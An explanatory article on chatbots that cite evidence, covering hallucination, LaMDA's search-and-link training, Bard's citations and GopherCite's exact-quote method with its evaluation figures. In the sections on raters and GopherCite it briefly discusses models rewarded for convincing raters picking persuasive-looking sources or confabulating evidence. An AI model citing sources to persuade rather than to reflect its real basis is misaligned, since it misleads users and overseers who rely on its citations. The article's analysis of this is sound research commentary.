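# Language models that cite their evidence: LaMDA, GopherCite and the case for sources in dialogue systems

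## Why should a chatbot cite evidence for its answers?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models (computer programs that generate text) with further training in conversation. They will answer questions on almost any subject, but some of their answers are false, and readers can't tell which ones from the wording. One remedy is to have the chatbot attach citations, such as links, page titles or quotations, that show readers where to check a claim. Google's LaMDA, OpenAI's WebGPT and DeepMind's GopherCite, three research systems from 2021 and 2022, were early attempts to build models that do this.

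### How a model writes, and why it makes things up

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on numbers called the model's parameters. GPT-3, the model underneath WebGPT, has 175 billion of them. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, an algorithm goes through a vast collection of text, most of it from the web, and adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.

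Pre-training does not directly reward truth. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution*, point out that it only rewards predicting the next word, and that the text itself contains contradictions and falsehoods. A model learns many facts because they help it predict text, but misconceptions help too. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, call this an imitative falsehood. More data and computing power would not remove it, since training rewards repeating what people write. Other errors are failures of prediction, where the model has too little information and produces something plausible, such as a made-up date or surname. Nakano and colleagues use the word "hallucination" mainly for these errors, but in wider use it covers any plausible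 but false or unfounded statement from a language model.

The way developers test models may make matters worse. Most benchmarks count correct answers and give the same zero to a wrong answer and to "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, as cited in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), argue that such scoring rewards guessing and that later training reinforces the habit. If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly and only correct answers earn a point, a guess scores 0.2 points on average and declining scores zero. Under this rule, a model with any chance of being right does better by guessing. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the same guess scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, and guessing is better than declining only when the chance of being right is above one half.

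Jackson and colleagues work at Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, and their benchmark subtracts the point. Its questions have short, exact answers that only a specialist would be likely to know, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The instructions tell the model to answer only if confident and say that declining is better than being wrong. Besides the overall score, the firm publishes a hallucination rate:

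$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{declined}}$$

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers.

On this measure the best models of late 2026 differ widely. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Low rates are therefore possible, but a model that knows more does not necessarily have a lower rate. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right, and its 11% rate means it gave about 5 wrong answers per hundred questions. Claude Opus 5.5's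 overall score of 48 works out at roughly 65 right and 17 wrong, so it gave more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but also over three times as many wrong ones.

These figures describe answers from memory. The current version of the test has 3,000 questions and allows no tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Many chatbots, by contrast, can search the web. The questions are also deliberately hard, so 59% is not an estimate of the error rate in ordinary conversation. The weakness still matters when a chatbot can search because, as Jackson and colleagues note, a model that misjudges the limits of its knowledge may not search when it needs to.

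### Fine-tuning, raters and retrieval

Pre-training by itself yields a model that continues text. Fine-tuning turns it into one that answers questions: developers carry on the training with a much smaller set of examples, often demonstrations by people of the behaviour they want. Imitation is unlikely to take a model far beyond the skill of the demonstrators, so developers also pay people to judge the model's own answers. These raters typically see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. From many such choices a second model, the reward model, learns to give any answer a score. In WebGPT's version, the gap between two scores translates into the probability that a rater would prefer answer A to answer B:

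$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. If they are equal, the rater is equally likely to choose A or B. If A's score is one point higher, the rater would choose A about 73% of the time.

Developers can use the reward model's scores in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In reranking, the parameters stay fixed. The system samples several answers (Nakano and colleagues tried 4, 16 and 64) and returns the highest-scoring one, which takes more computation for every question. Both methods favour the answers raters prefer, and a rater who cannot tell a false answer from a true one will prefer the false one whenever it reads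 better.

Retrieval addresses the reliance on memory. The system fetches documents, usually with a search engine, and gives their text to the model together with the question. This makes a grounded response possible, one whose claims about the world have an identifiable outside source behind them. The combination is older than today's language models. Nakano and colleagues trace it back to IBM's Watson, which used an external store of knowledge to beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In 2020 two systems named REALM and RAG joined a language model to a trained retriever. A retriever of this kind converts the question and every passage in a collection into lists of numbers, or vectors, and favours the passages whose vectors best match that of the question:

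$$p(\text{passage} \mid \text{query}) \propto \exp\big(\text{embed}(\text{passage}) \cdot \text{embed}(\text{query})\big)$$

Shuster and colleagues took retrieval into dialogue in 2021 and, in Nakano and colleagues' account, found that it reduced hallucination there.

In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber stress that standard retrieval-augmented generation has no built-in way to point to the documents it used. A developer has to add one to give readers sources they can check.

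### "Rethinking Search"

In May 2021, four Google researchers proposed a new kind of search system that would cite sources for its answers. *Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of someone asking about the health benefits and risks of red wine. A search engine returns a list of relevant pages and leaves the reader to work out the answer, while a language model gives a coherent answer without showing where it came from or how authoritative it is. The researchers call such models dilettantes. Training teaches a model assertions ("The sky is blue") but not which documents they came from, so the model cannot justify what it writes by citing a source. The researchers wanted answers like a good Wikipedia entry, with a link to a primary source for each factual assertion.

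They proposed a radical design in which a single model would learn the whole collection of documents, including their identifiers, and produce text and references together without using a search index. They also considered a simpler arrangement, in which an ordinary language model writes the answer and a separate "learning to cite" step then finds articles to support it. They warned that the citations might not fit the text because the two steps were so disconnected.

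The paper was a research proposal and did not include a working system. An article from HAI, Stanford's AI research institute, illustrated one hazard of letting a model answer directly. Stanford was founded in 1885, but the model in the article's example gave a different year.

Later developers kept the aim of using references to help people judge accuracy, but mostly dropped the original design. Nakano and colleagues credit Metzler and colleagues with the idea, yet WebGPT gets its documents from Bing, a search engine with a conventional index. Most of the field also relies on outside documents. Schreieder and colleagues count 126 approaches that draw on them when the model answers, against 25 that rely on knowledge inside the model, and most of the 25 only test how well existing models cite from memory. They found one relevant paper from 2021, 4 from 2022, 28 from 2023 and 96 from 2024.

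### What citations are supposed to achieve

The most obvious reason is that citations make answers easier for users to check. Someone who doubts an answer can open the cited page and read a passage instead of researching the matter from scratch. Li and colleagues add that citing sources spares developers from having to build a system that decides for itself what is true, which is nearly impossible beyond the simplest questions. The argument assumes, however, that people open the page. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023), in *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?*, favour citations but doubt this assumption, because a citation makes readers more inclined to trust a text and few readers will examine every one. If they are right, a bad citation could do more harm than no citation.

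Raters have a similar problem and are under more time pressure. Nakano and colleagues observe that an arbitrary claim may be technical, vague or partly subjective, and that checking it can take expertise even with a search engine. Whether a given passage supports the claim is a much narrower question, and developers can write an unambiguous procedure for answering it. Raters should therefore agree more often, and developers should need fewer judgements to train a model. Nakano and colleagues also note that a model rewarded for convincing raters has an incentive to pick the sources that look most convincing, whether or not they represent the evidence fairly.

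Citations also help readers spot outdated answers. A model's training data end at some date, while a search can find a page published this morning. This is an argument for retrieval, since a system could retrieve new pages without showing them. But a search can also return outdated pages, and a citation lets the reader see how old the source is. Shaier and colleagues give the example of a model that names Barack Obama as the current president of the United States, a statement that was once correct and still appears in many documents.

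Finally, citations give credit to the people who wrote the material. Shaier and colleagues want models to point to the training data that supports an answer, partly so that authors get recognition when a model reproduces their words. They write at one point that this would prevent copyright violations, but concede in their limitations that it does not solve copyright issues. The concession is sounder, because crediting an author does not give anyone permission to copy the work. A name in a list of links also may not bring the author any readers.

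### Which statements need a citation?

A chatbot that cited every sentence would be hard to read, and much of what it writes has no source to cite. Shaier and colleagues propose two tests for whether text needs a citation. The first is whether its source is obvious. If the user has supplied a document to translate or summarise, for example, no citation is necessary. If the source is not obvious, the text needs a citation only when it states what should be an objective truth rather than something subjective. Li and colleagues similarly ask for references behind every claim except debatable or subjective text.

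Conversation mixes statements that need a citation with statements that don't, and the two can be hard to tell apart. In one of Shaier and colleagues' examples, a chatbot says that penguins can jump up to six feet out of the water, which needs a citation, and adds that it thinks elephants can do the same, which under their scheme does not. "I think" makes the remark about elephants sound like an opinion, but it is a false factual claim. Shaier and colleagues suggest sorting sentences by whether they sound subjective, but a program that did this would let through any falsehood introduced with a phrase like "I think".

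For common knowledge, the rule has the opposite problem and requires unnecessary citations. Another of their examples, the statement that the current president is not a penguin, needs a citation under the rule because it is objective and has no obvious source. Human writers don't cite such statements because no reader would doubt them, but the two tests make no allowance for that. The tests also give little guidance on greetings, thanks or sympathy, which are neither objective truths nor quite opinions. A more workable rule would require a citation wherever a statement is checkable and a reader might reasonably doubt it or act on it. That rule takes judgement, and two careful people will apply it differently. The choice of rule also affects measurement, because the share of statements with adequate citations depends on which statements count as needing one.

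### Three questions to ask of a citation

A source supports a chatbot's claim only if the cited text, taken at its word, is enough to establish the claim, so a page that merely covers the same subject is not sufficient.

A cited claim can still be false, because sources can be wrong and a model may choose bad ones. When asked whether wishes succeed, WebGPT replied that a wish can come true by the power of thought. Nakano and colleagues present this answer as an example of quoting from an unreliable source.

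A citation is faithful if the model actually drew on the cited page to produce its answer, rather than citing a page that merely happens to support it. Shaier and colleagues ask only that the source support the answer, even if it was not the reason for it. That is reasonable for a user checking a single fact, but less satisfactory for anyone who wants to know how the system arrived at its answer, or how far to trust the next one.

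Suppose a user asks a chatbot when Stanford was founded. The correct answer is 1885. If the chatbot answers 1891 and links to a local-history page that gives that year, the source supports the claim, but the claim is false. If it answers 1885 and links to a page about the campus chapel that mentions no founding date, the claim is true but unsupported. In a third case, the chatbot answers 1885 and links to a page that confirms it, but the model produced the year from memory and the system searched for a matching page only afterwards. A reader who follows the link will find nothing wrong, yet the page had no influence on the answer. If the model had produced 1891 instead, the same search could have returned the local-history page.

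## How did LaMDA learn to look up its claims and link to sources?

LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) is a family of chatbot models that Google presented in January 2022. Google built it for open-ended conversation, including factual questions. Its developers put much of their effort into making the replies sensible, interesting and safe, but they also trained the model to check its drafts with a search tool and link to what it found.

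Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe models with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters. About half of the pre-training data consisted of conversations from public forums. A first round of fine-tuning then taught the model both to write replies and to rate them, using labels from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. For each message from a user, the model produces several candidate replies, drops those it rates as unsafe and returns the one with the highest value of

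$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

This is reranking in which the model scores its own responses. The formula has no term for sources, which a second round of fine-tuning introduced.

### Draft first, then search

The second round gave LaMDA access to a toolset of a search system, a calculator and a translator. The toolset passes a line of text to all three, and any tool that can't handle the input returns nothing. For "135+7721" the calculator returns "7856", and for "How old is Rafael Nadal?" the search system returns "Rafael Nadal / Age / 35". The search system can also return short snippets of web pages with their URLs.

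The model first drafts a reply from memory. It then takes the conversation and the draft as input and writes a query for the toolset. When a snippet comes back, the model reads it along with everything so far and produces either another query or a final reply. The first word of its output determines whether the rest goes to the toolset or to the user. If the draft gives Nadal's age as 31 and the snippet gives 35, the model should rewrite the sentence with 35. The developers cap the number of queries so that the loop cannot run forever.

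Thoppilan and colleagues show the whole process in a conversation about the Australian sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. One of them asked LaMDA what it thought of her sculptures. LaMDA's draft reply praised them and added that Gascoigne was one of the artists who inspired Joan Miró. The dates don't fit this plausible-sounding claim, because Miró's active years ended in the late 1960s, before Gascoigne had held a single solo exhibition. The model sent the toolset the query "Miró and Gascoigne" and got back a snippet from a museum's online collection about how late in life Gascoigne began to exhibit. It then sent the same query again and got the second-ranked snippet, from the same page, which mentioned that Gascoigne had practised ikebana, Japanese flower arrangement, before turning to sculpture. The final reply left out Miró, called Gascoigne's life inspiring, mentioned the flower arrangement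 and gave the museum's URL.

The model dropped the claim about Miró because nothing in the snippets supported it, not because they refuted it. It could drop a true claim for the same reason if the search failed to find support. The new claim is also about a different subject. That hardly matters in a chat about art, but a user who had asked which artists Gascoigne influenced would have got no answer.

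This turned out to be a general weakness. In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) tested LaMDA's research step and other systems that research and revise a finished text, using factual statements, chains of reasoning and dialogue. LaMDA and an older system called EFEC preserved the original meaning only 6 to 40% of the time, while their own system did so more than 90% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the earlier systems were not designed for such a wide range of texts.

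Most systems with retrieval search first and write afterwards. Thoppilan and colleagues had LaMDA write first and then search, so that they could train for groundedness without losing the gains in quality and safety from the first round. The largest model kept those gains, with the share of sensible replies going from 92.8% to 92.3% and the share of safe ones from 94.6% to 95.2%.

The order also affects whether a citation is faithful. The remark about flower arrangement came from the museum's page, so that link is faithful. But when a snippet only confirms the draft, LaMDA may attach a link to something it wrote from memory. The page still has some influence, since a snippet that contradicted the draft could have changed the reply.

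### How crowdworkers taught it to research

LaMDA learned to look up its claims and link to sources by imitating people. The developers had noticed that crowdworkers made well-supported claims more often when they could use the toolset, so they collected examples of crowdworkers using it to correct the model. Some crowdworkers chatted with LaMDA, and others read earlier conversations. The main set has 4,000 dialogues with 40,000 turns.

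Crowdworkers checked each of LaMDA's statements for claims that might need an outside source. They left a statement unchanged if it had no such claim, or if the claim was only about the character LaMDA was playing or was common sense. Otherwise, they researched the claim with the same text-only tools that the model would use later, and could then rewrite the statement. If they used material from the open web, they had to include the URL, either at the end of the message or as a link on particular words. Their queries and rewrites gave the model examples of what to do at each step of the loop.

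In a smaller set of 1,000 dialogues with 9,000 turns, crowdworkers labelled the model's own queries and rewrites as correct or incorrect instead of correcting them. The developers used these labels to train the model to rank its candidates.

These instructions partly settle which statements need a citation. A claim about Julius Caesar's year of birth needs a source, but "I baked three cakes last week" does not, because an invented character says it. Unlike Shaier and colleagues' tests, the developers' rules also exempted common knowledge. They counted a claim as common knowledge if three crowdworkers all knew it to be true, but this rule can fail because three people can share a misconception.

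### What "citation accuracy" measures

Thoppilan and colleagues report three measures that concern facts and sources:

$$\text{groundedness} = \frac{\text{replies whose claims known sources can support}}{\text{replies with claims about the external world}}$$

$$\text{informativeness} = \frac{\text{replies whose claims known sources can support}}{\text{all replies}}$$

$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\text{replies that give the URLs of their sources}}{\text{replies with explicit claims, other than well-known facts}}$$

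Suppose a chatbot gives 100 replies. Twenty are small talk, such as "That's a great idea", and 80 make claims about the world. Known sources can support the claims in 60 of the 80. Ten of the 80 state only well-known facts, so 70 need a citation, and 49 of those include a URL. Groundedness is 60/80, or 75%; informativeness is 60/100, or 60%; and citation accuracy is 49/70, or 70%. Adding more small talk would lower informativeness and leave the other two unchanged.

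The name "citation accuracy" is misleading because the metric measures how often the chatbot gave a URL when it needed one, not whether the page supports the claim. In the example, the figure would still be 70% if all 49 links led to irrelevant pages.

Groundedness does not measure whether a linked page supports a reply's claims. Raters were told to check every factual claim with their own search tool and to mark a reply as incorrect if any of its information went against the general consensus they found. They also had to reject a reply if its link would not open. But a rater who confirmed a claim on one website could pass a reply that linked to another, whatever the linked page contained, or a reply with no link at all. Later measures of support have raters compare the claim with the cited text, and GopherCite makes that comparison easier by showing an exact quote instead of only a link.

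### Results

For the test, each model replied to 784 turns of conversation from *Wizard of Wikipedia*, an existing collection of dialogues on many topics. Three crowdworkers judged each reply, and the majority decided. Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) write in *LaMDA*, a post on Google's research blog, that the developers designed this test set to be especially difficult.

| Model | Groundedness (%) | Informativeness (%) |
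|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only, 2 billion parameters | 45.0 | 29.2 |
| Pre-trained only, 8 billion | 47.1 | 29.5 |
| Pre-trained only, 137 billion | 57.9 | 41.3 |
| Tuned for quality and safety, 137 billion | 67.9 | 50.5 |
| LaMDA with search, 2 billion | 53.0 | 41.8 |
| LaMDA with search, 8 billion | 64.6 | 50.2 |
| LaMDA with search, 137 billion | 73.2 | 62.3 |

The largest LaMDA also reached 65% citation accuracy, which means that about a third of the replies that needed a URL had none.

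Larger models were more grounded, with or without fine-tuning. Thoppilan and colleagues suggest that larger models can memorise more uncommon facts. But the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter LaMDA was more grounded than a model 17 times as big that had only been pre-trained.

Tuning for quality and safety improved LaMDA's groundedness more than search did. Groundedness rose by 15.3 points between the pre-trained model and the full LaMDA, and 10 of those points came from the tuning, before the model had any tools. The tuning may have helped because crowdworkers rating sensibleness were instructed to reject anything that seemed factually wrong. Adding search contributed the other 5.3 points, though with samples of this size, chance could account for a few of them.

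Groundedness and informativeness share a numerator, so dividing informativeness by groundedness gives the share of replies that contained a claim about the world. That share was about 85% for the full LaMDA (62.3 divided by 73.2) and 74% for the version without search. With search, the number of replies with well-supported claims rose from about 50 to 62 in every hundred, while the number with at least one unsupported claim only fell from 24 to 23.

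The developers also had crowdworkers write replies to the same kind of conversation. LaMDA was more informative than crowdworkers without search tools, but far less informative than those who had them. The crowdworkers with search tools are the fairer comparison for a model that can search, but neither group sets a high standard because, as Thoppilan and colleagues point out, the crowdworkers had little training and no incentive to write especially good replies.

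### Where it went wrong

In some of the published conversations, LaMDA links to a source but gives a wrong answer. One user asked how many apples would remain if someone who had 184,624 gave away 18,371. LaMDA answered that six were left and linked to a page on a homework help website. The correct answer is 166,253, and the toolset included a calculator. A reply like this still counts as a success under the definition of citation accuracy because it gives a URL.

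In another conversation, a user tried to trick LaMDA by asking when Yuri Gagarin landed on the moon. LaMDA correctly replied that Gagarin was the first person in space and that there was no evidence he had landed on the moon, and it linked to a history website. A few turns later, the user asked what Gagarin had collected there, and LaMDA said he had brought back samples of moon rock. It gave no source for this claim, which contradicted its earlier answer.

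Thoppilan and colleagues also had LaMDA play roles, including Mount Everest, simply by starting the conversation with a greeting in which LaMDA introduced itself as the mountain and invited questions. In the example they chose to publish, LaMDA names the first climbers to reach the summit and gives Edmund Hillary's age at the time and the number of deaths in 2019, each with a link to Wikipedia. Crowdworkers talked to this version and rated 65% of its replies as helpful, meaning both correct and useful, compared with 18% for a pre-trained model in the same role. But about 30% of its replies contained facts that the raters could not attribute to any known source. In a second role, recommending music, LaMDA gave a broken link in about 7% of replies.

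The training rules don't fit Mount Everest well. Crowdworkers had learned not to check claims about the character LaMDA was playing, which makes sense for three imaginary cakes. When LaMDA plays Mount Everest, however, a statement about "my" height is a claim about the real world and needs checking. This may explain some of the unsupported facts, but Thoppilan and colleagues did not test it.

"LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" also acknowledges that the model could misreport what authoritative sources contain, even after fine-tuning. The researchers had made progress only on "simple questions of fact", and more complex reasoning remained an open problem. They did little to compare crowdworkers' ratings with experts' ratings and did not study where crowdworkers disagreed with each other. All the fine-tuning and test data were in English. The paper describes LaMDA as a recipe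 for building such models, not as a finished product.

### From LaMDA to Bard

A year later, on 6 February 2023, Google's chief executive announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a much smaller version of LaMDA. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) wrote that Bard drew on information from the web, and that testing would ensure its answers met a high bar for "groundedness in real-world information". In an advertisement for the launch, Bard answered a question about the James Webb Space Telescope by suggesting, among other things, that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Coulter, reporting for Reuters, pointed out that the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had taken the first ones in 2004.

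Bard opened to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. In the announcement, *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023) called it "a direct interface to an LLM" (a large language model) and did not mention a research step like LaMDA's. Users could check an answer by clicking a "Google it" button, which suggested search queries and opened the results in a new tab. The announcement included an example of an answer that needed checking, in which Bard gave the wrong scientific name for a common houseplant.

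Bard cited sources from the start, but rarely. According to Google's FAQ, reproduced in Search Engine Land's *Google explains why Bard rarely lists citations and links to content creators*, Bard was meant to generate original content and would cite a web page if it quoted from it at length. Bard therefore usually gave no source for an ordinary factual answer in its own words. In LaMDA's training, by contrast, crowdworkers added a URL when a reader might need to check a claim. When Search Engine Land put the same question to Bard and to Microsoft's Bing Chat, only Bing Chat linked to its sources.

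Bard gained numbered citations in May 2023, after it had stopped using LaMDA. In *What's ahead for Bard*, posted on 10 May, Hsiao (2023) wrote that Google had recently moved Bard to a newer model, PaLM 2, and promised more precise citations the following week. Google's release notes for 15 May describe numbers beside parts of a response that users could click to find the matching source. The numbers appeared only on responses that had sources, and 9to5Google noted that most responses still had none.

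On 19 September Google changed Bard's "Google it" button so that people could use it to check answers. According to Pinsky (2023), in *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services*, when a user clicked the button, Bard would look for web content to substantiate its response and highlight the statements it could evaluate. Users could then see supporting or contradicting information. Like LaMDA, Bard searched after drafting, but its users saw the unchecked draft first, and had to request the check and make any corrections themselves. According to the release notes, the links "do not imply these sources informed Bard's initial response".

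Google renamed Bard to Gemini in February 2024. Google's help page *View related sources from Gemini Apps* still says that Gemini will link to a web page when it quotes a large amount of text from it. The page says that other answers may include links to sources and related content, but that some have none.

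## How did GopherCite learn to back its answers with exact quotes?

GopherCite was a question-answering system that DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, presented in March 2022. It answered a question with a short claim and a word-for-word quote from a web page, whereas LaMDA gave only a link. GopherCite had 280 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest LaMDA, but it answered one question at a time and could not handle follow-ups.

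*GopherCite* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), a post on DeepMind's blog, compares the GopherCite model with Gopher, the language model they built it on. When they asked how many times Lake Placid had hosted the Winter Olympics, Gopher named 1932, 1936 and 1980, but it had made up 1936. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage that gives 1932 and 1980.

GopherCite learned to choose its quotes mostly from people's ratings of its own answers. A separate mechanism made sure that it copied them exactly.

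### A claim, a title and a quote

GopherCite writes its answer and its evidence as one continuous piece of text, a method that *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) calls inline evidence. The claim comes first, in angle brackets, followed by the document's title in round brackets and the quote in square brackets, with percent signs separating the parts. A program can then split the text and display the claim and the quote in separate boxes. In one example, the claim is "A Great Dane dog", the title is "Scooby-Doo" and the quote is a sentence that lists the cartoon's characters.

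A language model writes from left to right, so this order means that it settles on an answer before it picks a quote:

$$P(\text{answer, evidence} \mid q, c) = P(\text{answer} \mid q, c) \times P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{answer}, q, c)$$

Here $q$ is the question and $c$ is the text of the documents that the search returned. Suppose the model gives the answer "two" a probability of 0.6 and, once it has written "two", gives a particular quote a probability of 0.5. The probability of that answer with that quote is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Because the model writes the answer before the quote, a developer can also supply a ready-made claim and have the model look for evidence.

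The order also raises the question of whether the citations are faithful. In the podcast interview *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Filan (2022) suggested to Irving, one of GopherCite's developers, that the model's training objective was "basically to confabulate convincing-sounding evidence". Irving replied that the model reads the document before it writes the answer, so one at least knows which document it had been given. He thought that finding out where an answer really came from was a task for research into the inner workings of models. Menick and colleagues likewise do not try to guarantee that a quote reflects the reason for the answer.

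GopherCite also gives only one quote per answer, and some claims need more. For instance, supporting the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher would require listing every president's occupation. Irving told Filan that the project aimed to get a single quote right first and add multiple quotes later.

### How the system keeps quotes exact

Language models make mistakes when they copy text. After its first round of fine-tuning, the largest model reproduced passages perfectly about 75% of the time. An altered quote is worse than none, because readers expect the words inside quotation marks to match the source exactly.

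The solution was constrained sampling, in which a program blocks some tokens by setting their probability to zero. While the model writes the claim, the program allows any token. Inside the round brackets, it allows only tokens that spell out the title of one of the documents given to the model. Inside the square brackets, the first token has to occur in those documents, and every later token has to continue the same passage or close the quote. Suppose a page reads "Lake Placid hosted the Winter Olympics in 1932 and 1980" and the model has quoted as far as "in". It can write "1932" or end the quote, but it cannot write "1936", however high a probability it gave that year.

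Constrained sampling guarantees that a quote is exact, but not that it is relevant or sufficient evidence. When Menick and colleagues applied it to Gopher without fine-tuning the model, raters accepted only 20.7% of its answers to questions that called for an explanation.

### Learning from its own best answers

Training required examples of good answers in the new format, but no suitable collection existed. For LaMDA and WebGPT, people had written demonstrations, which is expensive. Menick and colleagues instead used few-shot prompting, putting a few worked examples before a new question so that Gopher would continue the pattern. Gopher generated tens of thousands of candidate answers, and paid raters selected the good ones, leaving about 5,000 for training.

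Most of the questions came from two public datasets. Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google, which usually have short factual answers. ELI5 comes from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations, such as why a touchscreen doesn't work with gloves on.

Raters judged every answer on two points. An answer was plausible if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, and supported if the quote was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. One answer named the cathedral as the most famous building in Rennes, but the quoted description of the cathedral did not mention fame, so raters marked the answer as plausible but unsupported. Another answer was that strawberries have their seeds on the outside because they are the only fruit that does. The quote contained this claim, but the claim did not explain anything,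 so the answer was supported but not plausible. GopherCite's main measure is the share of answers that are both supported and plausible.

The raters saw the page title and the quote but no link, and were told not to search the web. Unlike LaMDA's raters, they had to judge each claim by the evidence shown, but they were also less likely to notice when a quote was wrong. Menick and colleagues accepted only crowdworkers whose ratings matched their own at least 85% of the time. In the first trial, 24 of 100 people passed, and the pool eventually grew to 113.

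Supervised fine-tuning on the selected answers lasted 60 steps of 128 examples each. The researchers stopped that early so that the model would learn the format while keeping the variety of Gopher's answers.

Next, the researchers trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters, a fortieth of the size of the model that wrote the answers. They trained it on 33,242 pairs of answers, with the better answer in each pair labeled. The reward model received only the information shown to the raters (the question, the answer and the quote), and it also learned to predict whether an answer was supported and plausible.

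The researchers generated 5,817 of the labelled pairs, more than one in six, without raters. They used FEVER, a fact-checking dataset of claims with matching evidence from Wikipedia. In some of these pairs the two answers were identical, but one came with the right quote and the other with random sentences, so the reward model could tell them apart only by the quote. When the researchers checked 50 of the generated pairs, they agreed with 87% of the labels.

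The last stage was reinforcement learning. Without a brake, this kind of training can push a model towards a single sort of answer that the reward model likes. The algorithm therefore minimised a weighted sum of two quantities:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}$$

The first, $L_{\text{reward}}$, falls as the expected reward rises. The second, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have drifted from those of the initial model. A small $\alpha$ allows higher rewards but reduces variety, and the researchers set it to 0.1. They also subtracted points for formal errors such as an empty quote or a wrong title, because their constrained sampling was still a prototype.

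The cycle of collecting ratings and retraining ran four times on questions with short answers, then twice more to extend the system to ELI5.

### Choosing among 64 answers

GopherCite sends the user's question unchanged to Google Search, whereas LaMDA wrote its own queries. GopherCite retrieves up to ten pages, then generates up to 64 answers for reranking. It uses one page for each answer and cycles through the pages.

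So reranking picks a source as well as an answer. A system that writes only one answer has to use the top search result, even if it is useless, but one that writes 64 can draw on other pages. This probably explains part of the large gains from reranking.

### What was in the test

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on small, heavily filtered subsets of the two datasets. From Natural Questions they removed every question whose wording, answer or Wikipedia page also appeared in the training data. They also removed questions that the dataset's own annotators couldn't answer. This left 307 questions. Raters could skip questions, and only 115 had ratings for every system in the comparison. If the raters tended to skip the confusing ones, the remaining questions were easier than the original set.

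For ELI5, the researchers wanted human answers with sources to compare against, so they kept only questions whose top-rated Reddit answer contained a link. They also dropped questions with very long or very short top answers. They drew 150 of the remaining questions at random, and 121 of these had ratings for every system. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that the filter favours well-posed questions that sources can answer. It also favours good human answers, which makes the comparison with people harder for the model. So neither score estimates how GopherCite would do on whatever people happened to ask.

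### How often the answers were supported and plausible

These are the main results, with 90% confidence intervals:

| System | Natural Questions, 115 questions (%) | ELI5, 121 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' answer and evidence | 83.5 ± 5.7 | – |
| Annotators' answer, most similar sentence | 51.3 ± 7.7 | – |
| Annotators' answer, first sentence of the page | 19.1 ± 6.0 | – |
| Annotators' answer, random sentence | 3.5 ± 2.8 | – |
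| FiD-DPR, an earlier question-answering system | 58.3 ± 7.6 | – |
| Prompted Gopher, closest-matching passage | – | 42.1 ± 7.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one answer | 50.4 ± 7.7 | 36.4 ± 7.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9 ± 7.5 | 46.3 ± 7.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 64 | 80.0 ± 6.1 | 57.9 ± 7.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with reranking | 74.8 ± 6.7 (best of 64) | 66.9 ± 7.0 (best of 16) |

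The rows with the annotators' answers differ only in the evidence, yet their scores range from 3.5% to 83.5%. A correct answer with a poor quote usually fails, so the evaluation mainly tests the choice of quotes. Even the annotators' own evidence failed to satisfy the raters for about one question in six.

The score of 80.0% looks close to the human 83.5%, but the sample is too small to show whether the two really differ. Menick and colleagues calculate the margin from the proportion and the number of questions, which for 80% of 115 questions gives

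$$1.645 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{115}} \approx 0.061$$

The factor 1.645 gives a 90% interval, which runs from about 74% to 86% and includes the human score. GopherCite succeeded on 92 questions and the annotators on 96. Halving the margin would have required four times as many questions, or 460.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that this formula is unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions and recommends other methods. The choice of method makes little difference for this score, since the Wilson interval, a common alternative, runs from 73% to 85%.

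Other problems with the figures matter more. The Natural Questions raters came from the same pool that had supplied the training ratings, so the reward model had been trained on their preferences, while the ELI5 raters were new. The researchers also reported scores for the number of samples that did best on each test set (64 for Natural Questions and 16 for ELI5), which slightly inflates both scores.

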